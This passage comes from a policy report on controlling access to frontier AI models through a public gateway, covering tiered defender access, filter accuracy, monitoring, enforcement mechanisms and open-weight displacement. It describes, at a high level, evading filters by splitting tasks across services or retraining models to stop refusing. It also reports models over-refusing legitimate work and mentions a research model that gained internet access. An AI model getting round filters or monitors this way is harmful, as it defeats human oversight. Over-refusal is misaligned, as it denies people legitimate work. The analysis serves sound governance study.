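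The gap between accounts widened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares ordinary accounts with those in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of test tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit with an ordinary account and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. The model was the same, so the difference comes from what OpenAI permits. Even Daybreak Blue users got full answers to only 3.5 per cent of a wider set of advanced cyber requests.

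By November OpenAI had a further access level, Daybreak Red, for offensive testing. At first, it gave its new GPT-6 Cyber model to only a few approved Red customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Google's Fairwind programme offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails.

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It released Mythos in June, describing it as "the same underlying model as Fable 5" with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Only a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos, while Fable was public. Access to the latest version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, still requires vetting. In October the company opened three access tiers to security teams. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's ordinary models "block most cyber work" and that the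 company is still trying to reduce false positives in secure coding.

The companies treat biology separately from cybersecurity, so a security engineer who passes the cyber check gets no extra access to biology capabilities. OpenAI admits only vetted organisations to its biology programme and reviews what they intend to do. Members can get help with some laboratory work that ordinary users can't, but OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the highest-risk categories.

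A public gateway could copy the tiers, but its operator would have to decide who does the vetting. The IndiaAI portal already approves projects one by one, so it has staff who read applications. But they would need to learn to assess a penetration tester or a virology laboratory, which takes different skills from judging whether a start-up needs 200 GPUs.

### The case for differential access

Differential access means giving defenders more access to a capability than unknown users get. Its supporters point out that the same capability serves attack and defence. If a company withholds it from everybody, hospitals and banks cannot use it to defend themselves, while a determined attacker may still find another supplier or use an open-weight model. Releasing it to everybody at once lets attackers use it before defenders have fixed any vulnerabilities. Early access gives defenders time to make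 those fixes first.

From April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software early use of the company's strongest model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* gives the reason that these organisations had "a window of time" to fix flaws before similar models spread. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also refers to a "defender's window".

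The head start is useful only if defenders use it to repair flaws. According to Shao, researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. A similar study in July produced less than a fifth as many Linux exploits. These figures don't show how many flaws were fixed. Somebody has to write each repair, and then the owners of millions of machines have to install it. If the models find flaws five times faster but repairs come at the old pace, most of the head start is wasted, and attackers have a reason to steal the list of unrepaired flaws.

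Choosing which defenders get access is also difficult. A large technology company passes vetting easily and has engineers who can use the model. A district hospital needs the help more but may have neither the paperwork nor the staff. In a public programme, a state agency could run the tests for the hospital and give it a list of repairs without giving it the tool, which the companies' programmes mostly don't do. India's CERT-In already approves private firms to audit computer systems, so an Indian gateway would already have a list of firms to admit.

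The companies also have a commercial interest in tiered access. Shao reports a forecast from the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double this year to $51.3 billion, and writes that OpenAI sees the market as an important way to gain more business customers. This interest doesn't make the companies' argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for figures on repairs from someone else.

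### How often filters are right

A filter's detection rate is the share of harmful requests it stops, and its wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it stops. A company can easily improve either rate by making the other worse.

The table gives published results for two OpenAI models and one Anthropic filter. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed and ran the biology test in the first two rows. The other OpenAI tests are the company's own.

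| System and test | Stopped, of requests it should stop | Stopped, of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's biology requests | 66.2% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio's biology requests | 82.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompts designed to defeat its cyber safeguards | 59% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, the same prompts | 91.5% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's biology requests | 99.8% of severe ones, 97% of dual-use ones | 2.2% |
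| Constitutional Classifiers++, real traffic | Not given | 0.05% of all requests |

In SecureBio's results, Astra stopped 17 percentage points more of the requests it should have stopped than the older model did, but it also stopped nearly five times as many harmless ones. SecureBio also counted "soft" refusals, in which the model replies without really answering.

The cyber figures, which also appear in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), rise from 59 to 91.5 per cent, but the comparison favours the new model because other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to get past earlier versions. Even at 91.5 per cent, someone who sent ten such prompts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past Astra at least once, if attempts were independent. These tests covered the model alone, without the further filters OpenAI runs behind it.

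Filters have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. An early version refused far too much, but an updated one added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, testers found no single method that got answers to all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. A method that worked on three of the eight would not have counted as a success.

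Most of the saving in computation comes from checking conversations in two stages. A lightweight program monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a slower, more thorough program. Anthropic says this adds about 1 per cent to the computation required. OpenAI similarly uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation is about biology or security, and a reasoning model then compares the response with a written list of forbidden categories.

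Suppose the quick stage sends 98 per cent of harmful requests and 2 per cent of harmless ones to the careful stage, which then blocks 97 per cent of the harmful requests it receives and 2.5 per cent of the harmless ones. If the two stages make unrelated mistakes, together they block 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 95 per cent of harmful requests and 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.05 per cent of harmless ones. The careful stage, which is expensive to run, processes only about one request in fifty.

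This kind of classifier suits only a public gateway that runs the models itself, because a gateway that forwards requests to a company can't see the model's internal activity. That activity differs between models, so OpenAI trains and adjusts a separate classifier for each one. The operator of a gateway that hosts hundreds of models would therefore want to start with the few capable of serious harm. Most of Bhashini's translation and speech models probably don't need a classifier.

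A filter also has to cover every route to the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's biology classifiers had been missing from its contractors' exchanges for eleven months. Even perfect filters for ordinary customers would have made no difference to those conversations. A ministry that adopts a filter would need to ask which staff, contractors and test systems reach the model without going through the gateway.

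### Ten harmful requests in a million

Suppose a gateway receives a million requests, of which ten are harmful. Its filter catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. On average, it raises 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct alarms and 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 527 is correct.

If p is the share of requests that are harmful, t the detection rate and f the wrongful refusal rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

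pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, the share of alarms that are correct depends far more on f than on t. Catching every harmful request would only raise the number of correct alarms from 9.5 to 10. Lowering the wrongful refusal rate to 0.05 per cent would remove 4,500 false alarms, and about one alarm in 54 would then be correct.

But no operator knows p. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of ten, about one alarm in six would be correct, even with the original filter. An operator could estimate p by having people read a random sample of requests, but if only ten in a million were harmful, those people would have to read about 100,000 requests to expect to find one.

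As with flagged payments, the effect of a false alarm depends on how it is handled. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each one, the 5,000 false alarms in every million requests will take about 417 hours, or roughly ten weeks of full-time work. If the gateway refuses the requests instead, 5,000 honest requests will fail, mostly from nurses, chemists and programmers, who often use dangerous-sounding words in their ordinary work.

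Milder responses do less harm when a system wrongly suspects someone. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, so a user flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic still found that its biology filters were triggered too often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests Anthropic judged that most of the blocks had not been worth the disruption they caused.

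Checking who users are before filtering their requests changes the calculation. Suppose verified users send 900,000 of the million requests and unverified users the other 100,000. The gateway keeps the strict filter for unverified users and applies a lighter one to verified users. The lighter filter catches only 60 per cent of harmful requests but wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of harmless ones. The result depends on how many of the ten harmful requests come from verified users.

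| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught, of 10 | Honest requests flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter for everybody | 9.5 | 5,000 | 1 in 527 |
| Lighter filter for verified users, who send 1 of the 10 | 9.2 | 590 | 1 in 65 |
| Lighter filter for verified users, who send 9 of the 10 | 6.4 | 590 | 1 in 94 |

Using a weaker filter for verified users removes almost nine-tenths of the gateway's false alarms, whether or not verification keeps most of the harmful users out. If it does, the gateway misses hardly any more harmful requests than before. If it doesn't, the weaker filter is applied to the people who most need checking. Complaints fall in both cases, so the operator could be pleased and not notice that the filter was catching less.

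The bottom row could also result from the theft of a verified account. Such accounts are worth more to attackers than ordinary ones, which is why OpenAI requires individual members of its cyber programme to use phishing-resistant logins. It also sets a stricter boundary for accounts it considers high-risk.

Counting alarms per account helps too. Suppose 20,000 accounts send 50 requests each, and a single account sends all ten harmful ones. If false alarms fall at random, only about 40 honest accounts will have three or more, while the harmful account almost certainly will. Staff could then review about 40 accounts instead of 5,000 alarms. But an attacker can escape this check by spreading the ten requests over ten accounts, so the check needs some way to stop people from opening several. False alarms also tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, especially security researchers, rather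 than at random.

### A security researcher

A freelance tester hired to check a bank's website might ask for exploits all day, and on an ordinary account she would look just like an attacker. OpenAI says that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in a field where so much work is dual-use, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admits the limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

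Verification solves much of her problem, but it doesn't settle whether she may attack a particular website. In OpenAI's own demonstration, the user of the most permissive model names a target without including proof of permission in the request. OpenAI relies on vetting and account controls, and writes that wider access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether they have permission.

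A public gateway might borrow from Account Aggregator by having the bank sign a machine-readable permission, much like a consent artefact, that names the tester, the websites and the dates. The bank could show that it controls a website by publishing a code in the site's internet address records, as website owners already do to get security certificates. If an AI agent did the testing from inside the gateway, software could refuse connections to any site not on the list. This would be a protocol-level requirement because the software would compare an address with a list, without requiring a judgment about motives. The check would stop working once the gateway gave the exploit code to the tester, who could run it anywhere.

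### A student without an institution

The NAIRR pilot would have turned away a young woman who teaches herself security at home and belongs to no university or company, because it required affiliation with a US institution. She also couldn't use the industrial route into the AI Factories, which is for firms. India names students among its users, but a student normally proves that status with a letter from a college, which she doesn't have.

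The companies are more open to her in cybersecurity, where OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity and request access. An identity check shows that she is a real person. A system like Aadhaar could also show that she has only one account, if it recognises her fingerprints, which would make quotas and suspensions effective against her. These checks do not establish her skill or intentions, and she has no employer to discipline her.

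An affiliation is weaker evidence than it looks, however. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and scientists are the people a biology programme is meant to admit. An institution does offer someone to call when a pattern looks wrong, and it may have a safety committee that knows the project. Those are good reasons to ask for an affiliation when the capability is dangerous enough, but not to demand one from a beginner.

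For the student, the gateway could focus more on limiting the capability than on restricting who can use it. It could host deliberately vulnerable servers for her to practise on, with a modest quota, and give her access to more as she builds a track record. She could learn most of what a course would teach without receiving a tool aimed at somebody else's computer. Biology has no equally good substitute, because a simulated laboratory can still teach a real method.

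### A task split into harmless parts

In principle, people can get a harmful project past most filters by splitting it into steps that each look innocent. OpenAI's system card lists this among the threats the company plans for, and notes that people may spread the steps over several sessions, accounts, products and tools.

An operator has to connect the steps to see the whole task. OpenAI now gives its monitors more context on high-risk users so that they can look across conversations. But some requests arrive with nothing that links them to earlier ones. OpenAI says its separate monitor for models that act outside their instructions can't join such requests into a single history or automatically pause the conversation.

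Apps make this harder because all of a start-up's customers share its account. OpenAI lets such firms attach an identifier for each customer, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. A public gateway could require these identifiers, though it couldn't verify them.

Looking for combinations of requests also makes the base-rate problem worse. A programmer's 1,000 requests in a month form 499,500 pairs. If only one pair in a million looks suspicious by coincidence, the operator gets about one false alarm a month for every two such programmers, and there are far more combinations of three or four requests. The operator would also have to keep the content of everyone's requests long enough to compare them, which conflicts with the short retention periods that protect privacy.

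Ansari tested 20 controls on model use against different kinds of adversary and found them ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. That range includes a careless user who sends all the steps of a task from one account in one afternoon. But a patient user can split the steps among the public gateway, a commercial service and a model on a private computer, so that no operator can examine more than a fragment of the task.

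## Whether the controls can be enforced

Splitting a task among several services is a laborious way to get around a public gateway, and many people could avoid its controls by never using it. A state that wants to enforce a rule at the access layer has to ask whether the use passes through that layer, whether anybody detects the breach, whether the operator can stop it in time, and whether a sanction follows.

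The share of misuse that the controls stop is the share that passes through the public gateway, multiplied by the fraction of that misuse detected and the fraction of detected cases stopped. Suppose 1,000 people in a country use AI to forge bank letters, and 100 of them do it through the gateway. The gateway detects 80 of those and stops 60 before any letters go out, and the courts later punish 15. The state has stopped 6 per cent of the forgers and punished 1.5 per cent. If the gateway detected all 100 and still stopped three-quarters of those it detected, the number stopped would rise only to 75, because the other 900 forgers don't use the gateway.

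The answers also affect each other. If half of the 100 forgers hear about the filter and switch to a model on their own computers, the gateway will record half as many attempts at forgery. Its operator could honestly report this as a success, because its records look the same whether a forger has given up or switched. Displacement, the movement of users from a controlled route to one without the control, is therefore hard to detect from the gateway alone.

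### What computing providers can do

Heim and colleagues argue that companies renting out computing power could do much of a regulator's enforcement work. Governments already use private firms this way. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some, and banks must check customers and block some payments. Developing the most advanced AI models takes tens of thousands of chips, and few companies own that many, so a regulator could oversee many developers through a small number of providers.

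Heim and colleagues propose four roles for these providers, including securer and record keeper. As securers, providers would protect customers' models from theft, which matters for enforcement because a thief can run a stolen model without its owner's controls. Heim and colleagues think good providers can already stop opportunistic thieves but not well-resourced, expert ones. As record keepers, providers would keep the usage and identity records that investigators need.

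Providers acting as verifiers would check whether a customer's job matches its description. A provider could probably tell a large training run from a finished model serving the public, but it would have to read the customer's code or data to learn which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a required safety test.

As enforcers, providers would refuse, slow down, pause or end a customer's access. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible", because the provider controls the machines. Providers currently can't cut off a particular model unless they can see what their customers are running. If a provider bans a developer, another customer could therefore still load that developer's model, and the provider couldn't easily prevent it.

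On the IndiaAI portal, these powers belong mostly to the private suppliers. The portal can withdraw a project's allocation, but the supplier may then rent the same chips to the same customer at the market price unless its contract with the government forbids this. For a ban to work, the government would need to share a list of banned customers with the suppliers and require them to apply it to all their business.

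Somebody also has to check the providers. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, a register of advanced chip sales and perhaps licences. They worry most about providers that own an AI developer or partner closely with one, because both sides gain from rapid progress and could collude on false reports. A government that funds AI models has a milder conflict of interest. The IndiaAI Mission backs models and approves computing time, so suspending a project it chose would embarrass the officials who had to do it.

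Heim and colleagues' proposal also depends on other countries. They warn that if one country acts alone, risky projects may move to places with less oversight. As one remedy, they discuss selling advanced chips only to countries that join a common scheme. The United States and its allies could try this because they control the production of those chips, but India could not.

### Twenty mechanisms and whom they stop

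In a September 2026 study of twenty mechanisms, Ansari examined what can be enforced after training, when people are using a finished model. Six of the mechanisms are for monitoring, such as counting tokens or recording which region served a request. Seven are for verification, such as attestation or signing an AI agent's tool calls so that nobody can alter them later. The other seven are for enforcement, including access licences, filters, rate limits, off-switches and limits on what agents may do.

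He first rated how ready each mechanism was. A mechanism got the top rating if at least one major provider already had the underlying technology in production.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Token counts, account identity, filters, rate limits, off-switches |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Attestation for hosted models, logs of which parts of a model handled a request |
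| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer, a hardware certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

The top rating means only that the technology exists. Reports on tests of a model's capabilities receive it, for example, even though no provider signs them in a way that would let an outsider detect tampering. The same mechanism can also differ between companies. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, OpenAI offers a free checking service that developers call separately, Anthropic filters on its own servers, and Google lets customers adjust thresholds for several categories of harm. A law that required only "output filtering" would not specify which of these a company had to provide.

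Ansari then asked which adversaries each mechanism would stop. He considered adversaries of low, medium and high capability in four positions: the model's developer, the organisation that runs the model (the deployer), the user, and someone who retrains the model. Pairing each mechanism with each type of adversary gives 240 combinations. In 86 of these, the mechanism is not relevant to the adversary. He rated the mechanism as adequate in 38 of the other 154, about a quarter.

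The next table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms he found adequate against users and deployers.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Organisation running the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The zero is for a state that runs models on its own machines. Ansari rated seventeen mechanisms inadequate against such a state and three partly effective. Most of the mechanisms fail because they need the platform operator's cooperation. Attestation and signed tool calls do a little better because they rely on cryptographic keys that are hard to forge. His third partial rating, for rate limits, seems generous. He reasons that a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at scale, but a state with enough chips would not.

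A government that runs a public AI gateway also deploys AI itself, with the resources of a state. The controls can bind the gateway's users, but these mechanisms give outsiders little means of making the government follow the controls.

Retraining is another weak point, because someone who can change a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing requests. A separate filter on the platform still works after retraining, but only while the model runs there. A public gateway that lets users adapt its models would therefore need to keep its filters separate from the models.

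Ansari's results are more encouraging about the gateway's own powers. He judged that cloud platforms could use ten mechanisms as a main tool, national regulators seven, groups of countries acting together five, and an industry regulating itself only one. Platforms can use the most because every request they serve passes through their own systems. They can also add controls to other companies' models. Google, for example, runs its own check for suspected child abuse images on pictures its customers send to Anthropic's models. A public gateway could do the same with any model it hosts or forwards requests to.

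Ansari relied on the four providers' own documentation, which he searched for keywords rather than reading in full. He covered Amazon's documentation less thoroughly than the others'. The ratings don't cover open-weight models run on private machines, which displaced users are likely to turn to.

The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement. A second rater reassessed the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With only seven mechanisms, changing a single rating could move the higher figure by about 0.13. Nobody else rated the 240 combinations, so a count such as 13 or 6 could easily be off by a few. The result for states is more secure because it depends less on fine judgement, since a government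 with its own chips and a copy of the model doesn't need a provider's permission.

### How much AI use could pass through a public layer

India's portal offers 38,231 GPUs. To estimate what share of the country's AI use they could handle, we need to know how much computing serves India in total. That total has to include chips abroad, because many Indians use chatbots that run there.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 had the computing power of more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s. If India accounted for 5 per cent of the world's AI use, about 750,000 H100s' worth of computing would serve it. The portal's chips would then make up

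38,231 ÷ 750,000 ≈ 5.1 per cent.

That assumes every chip on the portal is as fast as an H100 and never idle. The 9.318 million GPU-hours approved by August 2026 equal only about 1,064 chips running continuously for a year (8,760 hours), or 0.14 per cent of the total.

India's true share of world use is uncertain, so the table shows three possibilities.

| India's share of world AI use | H100s' worth of computing | If all portal chips ran constantly | At the hours sanctioned |
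|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 300,000 | 12.7% | 0.35% |
| 5% | 750,000 | 5.1% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 2.5% | 0.07% |

These shares are probably too high, because companies have installed many more chips since 2025 and some of the portal's chips are slower than an H100. Even so, the first estimate is about 36 times the second. The portal's coverage depends much more on how many hours the government allocates than on how many chips it can list.

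The picture is more hopeful when measured in requests instead of computing power. At the speeds assumed earlier for metering, one GPU needs half a second to generate a 1,000-token answer with a 100-billion-parameter model, so the whole pool could in theory generate 6.6 billion such answers a day. Real servers might manage a tenth of that, or 660 million, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory. That would still be about a quarter of the roughly 2.5 billion prompts a day that ChatGPT was receiving worldwide in July 2025.

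A government that used all its chips to run one popular chatbot could handle a large share of its citizens' everyday questions. It would handle much less of the work that AI agents do, because a long programming task can use as much computing as thousands of short answers. India rents out most of its chips for projects, whose requests do not pass through the portal.

People also have less reason to stay with a public AI gateway than with UPI. A shopper uses UPI partly because the shopkeeper does, and both their banks have to be connected to it. Someone who wants a letter translated can use any model that works, regardless of which models other people use.

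### Downloadable models

Large companies have shown that a capable model is easy to run without anybody's gateway. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second US House committee reported that American companies' use of open-weight models from China was widespread and often hard to track. The models attracted companies because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

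Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the models' developers or has a commercial agreement with them. Alibaba can't meter or refuse Airbnb's requests, and an American public gateway couldn't either.

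The committees' Republican chairmen want Washington to act against Chinese models, so they had reason to choose striking examples. Their evidence shows that companies have a good alternative to hosted models, but it doesn't show that any company chose it because of safety controls. Airbnb, for example, was presumably not trying to avoid them. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) did raise the possibility that companies must choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones. To find out how much the restrictions matter, investigators would have to separate their effect from that of price.

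Criminals can use the same models. The committees write that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. An American AI developer reported this in September 2026, five months after Mythos Preview had appeared as a model too dangerous for general release. If that comparison is right, restricting access to Mythos Preview kept this level of skill out of general circulation for only about five months, though that may have been long enough to help defenders.

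Attackers are already using open models. According to public reports that the committees cite, an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it linked to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Such resellers sell access to hosted models without the provider's permission, so a provider may not know who is using an account even after carefully verifying it.

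The British agency also said that the attacks exploited known weaknesses and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Restricting access to the most advanced models would therefore have done little to stop them. The rise also doesn't show how many attackers turned away from hosted models because of refusals, since some may never have considered using one. Researchers would need to know how many had first tried a hosted model and been refused.

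A government that banned particular open-weight models would have trouble finding all the copies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face. Many may have hardly any users, but each is a separate file that somebody can rename and adapt again. India's own programme adds to the supply by offering downloadable models on AIKosh.

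### Subsidy and procurement

Supporters of public AI infrastructure can reply that most users do not want to escape the controls and will accept reasonable rules in exchange for cheap computing. The portal charges about ₹65 per GPU-hour, compared with global rates of ₹200 or more. A start-up that needs 10,000 GPU-hours would save at least ₹1.35 million (roughly US$14,000), which is a good reason to prove its identity and fill in some forms.

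The saving grows with the size of the job, so large users have the strongest reason to stay. Someone who needs one GPU for 20 minutes to retrain a small model on fraudulent letters saves about ₹45, and would gladly pay that to avoid showing identity papers. For the same reason, the threat of losing the subsidy would do little to deter a forger, although it could ruin a start-up halfway through a long project.

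The subsidy might therefore keep most honest users on the portal but few of the people the controls are meant to catch. It would still help prevent carelessness. If a start-up planning to release a model for medical advice skipped safety testing to save time, the portal could refuse it more chips until it had done the tests.

A ministry can also use procurement to enforce the controls, by requiring its suppliers to run AI for public services through the gateway. The House committees recommend a similar condition, barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Neither rule would cover a supplier's work for private customers, though a supplier might use the same system for all its work if that were easier.

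A ministry would also have to check which model a supplier was using. An auditor who looked only at spending would miss the Chinese models used by Airbnb and DoorDash, because the companies' accounts would show no payments to a Chinese developer. For hosted services, the ministry could compare the gateway's logs with the number of cases the supplier says it handled. If the supplier processed 100,000 benefit claims but the gateway recorded only 20,000 requests, the ministry should ask the supplier to explain the difference.

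### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

Operators of hosted models can act quickly once they decide to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

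Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the harm. A model that writes 100 tokens a second can produce 3,500 in that time, enough for several forged letters. An agent that needs hours to work its way through a company's network would make almost no progress. But the 35 seconds start only when the halt is ordered, and Anthropic took about three months to notice its models' first break-in, so a faster halt would have saved only seconds.

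OpenAI gives such orders to its own staff about its own computing jobs. The machines behind India's portal belong to many suppliers, which may use different software to manage them, and the portal has no switch that controls them all. The government could write a time limit for carrying out these orders into each supplier's contract, perhaps ten minutes, and test compliance with unannounced drills. It could act faster on hosted models, because the gateway can reject an account's next request.

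OpenAI mostly harms itself if it stops one of its research jobs by mistake, but a public gateway that wrongly suspends a start-up could also cut off thousands of farmers from a translation service in the middle of a harvest. The farmers and the start-up might reasonably expect notice and a hearing, which take much longer than 35 seconds. A sensible rule might let an official suspend an account immediately in an emergency, provided that someone else reviews the decision within a day or two.

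A halt cannot stop a copy that a customer has already downloaded. This is a serious limit for rented GPUs, because customers usually rent them to produce a model and take it elsewhere.

### Thirty-five years of money-laundering controls

Banks have been enforcing rules on behalf of governments for decades. A group of governments set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and more than 200 jurisdictions now follow its standards. Banks must identify their customers, monitor payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Ansari considers this the closest parallel to controlling the use of AI models and concludes that identity checks on huge numbers of transactions are feasible. Banks have shown that they can carry out the checks, though how much crime the checks prevent is a separate question.

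The direct evidence is poor. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), estimated that about $1.6 trillion was laundered worldwide in 2009. It thought that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent of criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 per cent. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) found somewhat better results in the European Union, where, from 2010 to 2014, authorities provisionally seized 2.2 per cent of estimated criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1 per cent.

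Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020) that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and costs businesses more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

Estimates of the cost vary widely too. A 2023 survey for LexisNexis Risk Solutions put the world's spending on financial crime compliance at $206 billion a year. The company sells compliance software, so it benefits if the problem looks large. A 2020 report by the US Government Accountability Office found much smaller burdens at the eleven American banks it studied. Direct costs were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at the three largest.

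The seizure rates are uncertain because nobody knows how much criminal money exists. If authorities recovered $3 billion a year, the rate would be 0.3 per cent if criminals made $1 trillion, but 0.1 per cent if they made $3 trillion. *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?*, a 2018 paper by Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday, concludes that the anti-money-laundering system largely cannot be evaluated without better data.

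Seizures may also be the wrong measure. A bank that turns away a drug dealer makes his life harder even if the police never seize his money. Bank records help to convict people of other crimes, and some people may never start laundering money because they expect to get caught. These benefits could be large, but they are hard to measure. The critics' figures make it hard to believe that the controls take much money from criminals, but they don't show how much crime there would be without the controls.

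A public AI gateway would lack some of the banks' advantages. A bank can freeze money that is still in an account, but a gateway can't take back an answer. Most criminals with a lot of money also return to the financial system eventually, because they want to spend it on something like a house, while a forger with a model on his own computer never has to return to the gateway.

Banking also has stronger sanctions, at least for the intermediaries. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to failures in its anti-money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. A government could threaten a private computing supplier with a similar penalty. But if a ministry runs the gateway itself, a fine would only move public money between departments, so enforcement would have to rely on penalties for named officials or on a court that could order changes.

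For large computing customers, however, the comparison with banks may be too pessimistic. Banks must look for rare crimes among billions of payments, and they report far more than the police can use. Europol found in 2017 that authorities investigated only about a tenth of the suspicious transactions reported to them. Few customers rent thousands of advanced chips at once, so an inspector could visit each of these customers and ask what they are building.

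## Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when changing or leaving a system is so difficult or expensive that users or governments stay with it despite its faults. It is the opposite of displacement, which weakens a control because people can leave too easily. A public gateway could have both problems at once, because a forger can leave in an afternoon while an honest start-up that has built its product on the gateway may not be able to afford to leave.

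Governments can also be locked in if a supplier owns the code they run or makes the only suitable chips. A bad rule in a shared standard can trap all its users, because anyone who drops the rule alone can no longer work with the others. These problems need different remedies. For example, letting start-ups move freely between two gateways doesn't free them from a bad rule that both gateways follow.

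### Why people stay with a worse standard

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each user as more people join, as telephones did. Switching costs are what a user loses by moving, such as the price of new software, staff time and old records. Together they protect a product with a large installed base (the people who already use it), even after a better one appears.

Suppose 100 clinics exchange patient records using an old standard. Its features are worth ₹20,000 a year to each clinic, and every other clinic it can exchange records with is worth another ₹1,000. A new standard has features worth ₹50,000, but moving to it costs ₹10,000 and the two standards are incompatible. The table gives the value to one clinic in the first year.

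| Other clinics that have moved | If this clinic stays | If this clinic moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ₹119,000 | ₹40,000 |
| 39 | ₹80,000 | ₹79,000 |
| 40 | ₹79,000 | ₹80,000 |
| 99 | ₹20,000 | ₹139,000 |

If all the clinics moved, each would be ₹20,000 better off. But the first to move would lose ₹79,000, so none wants to go first. Somebody would have to persuade about 40 of them to move together, and the rest would then follow for their own benefit.

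If a regulator made the two standards interoperable, so that clinics on one could exchange records with clinics on the other, a clinic that moved alone would still reach the other 99. It would get ₹139,000 instead of ₹119,000, without waiting for anyone else to move. Interoperability doesn't reduce the switching cost, however, so the clinic would still stay where it was if moving cost more than ₹30,000.

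### How people change apps on UPI

UPI is interoperable in this sense. A PhonePe user can pay a Google Pay user, whereas many earlier payment apps required the payer and the payee to have wallets with the same company. More than 600 banks and 200 apps take part in UPI.

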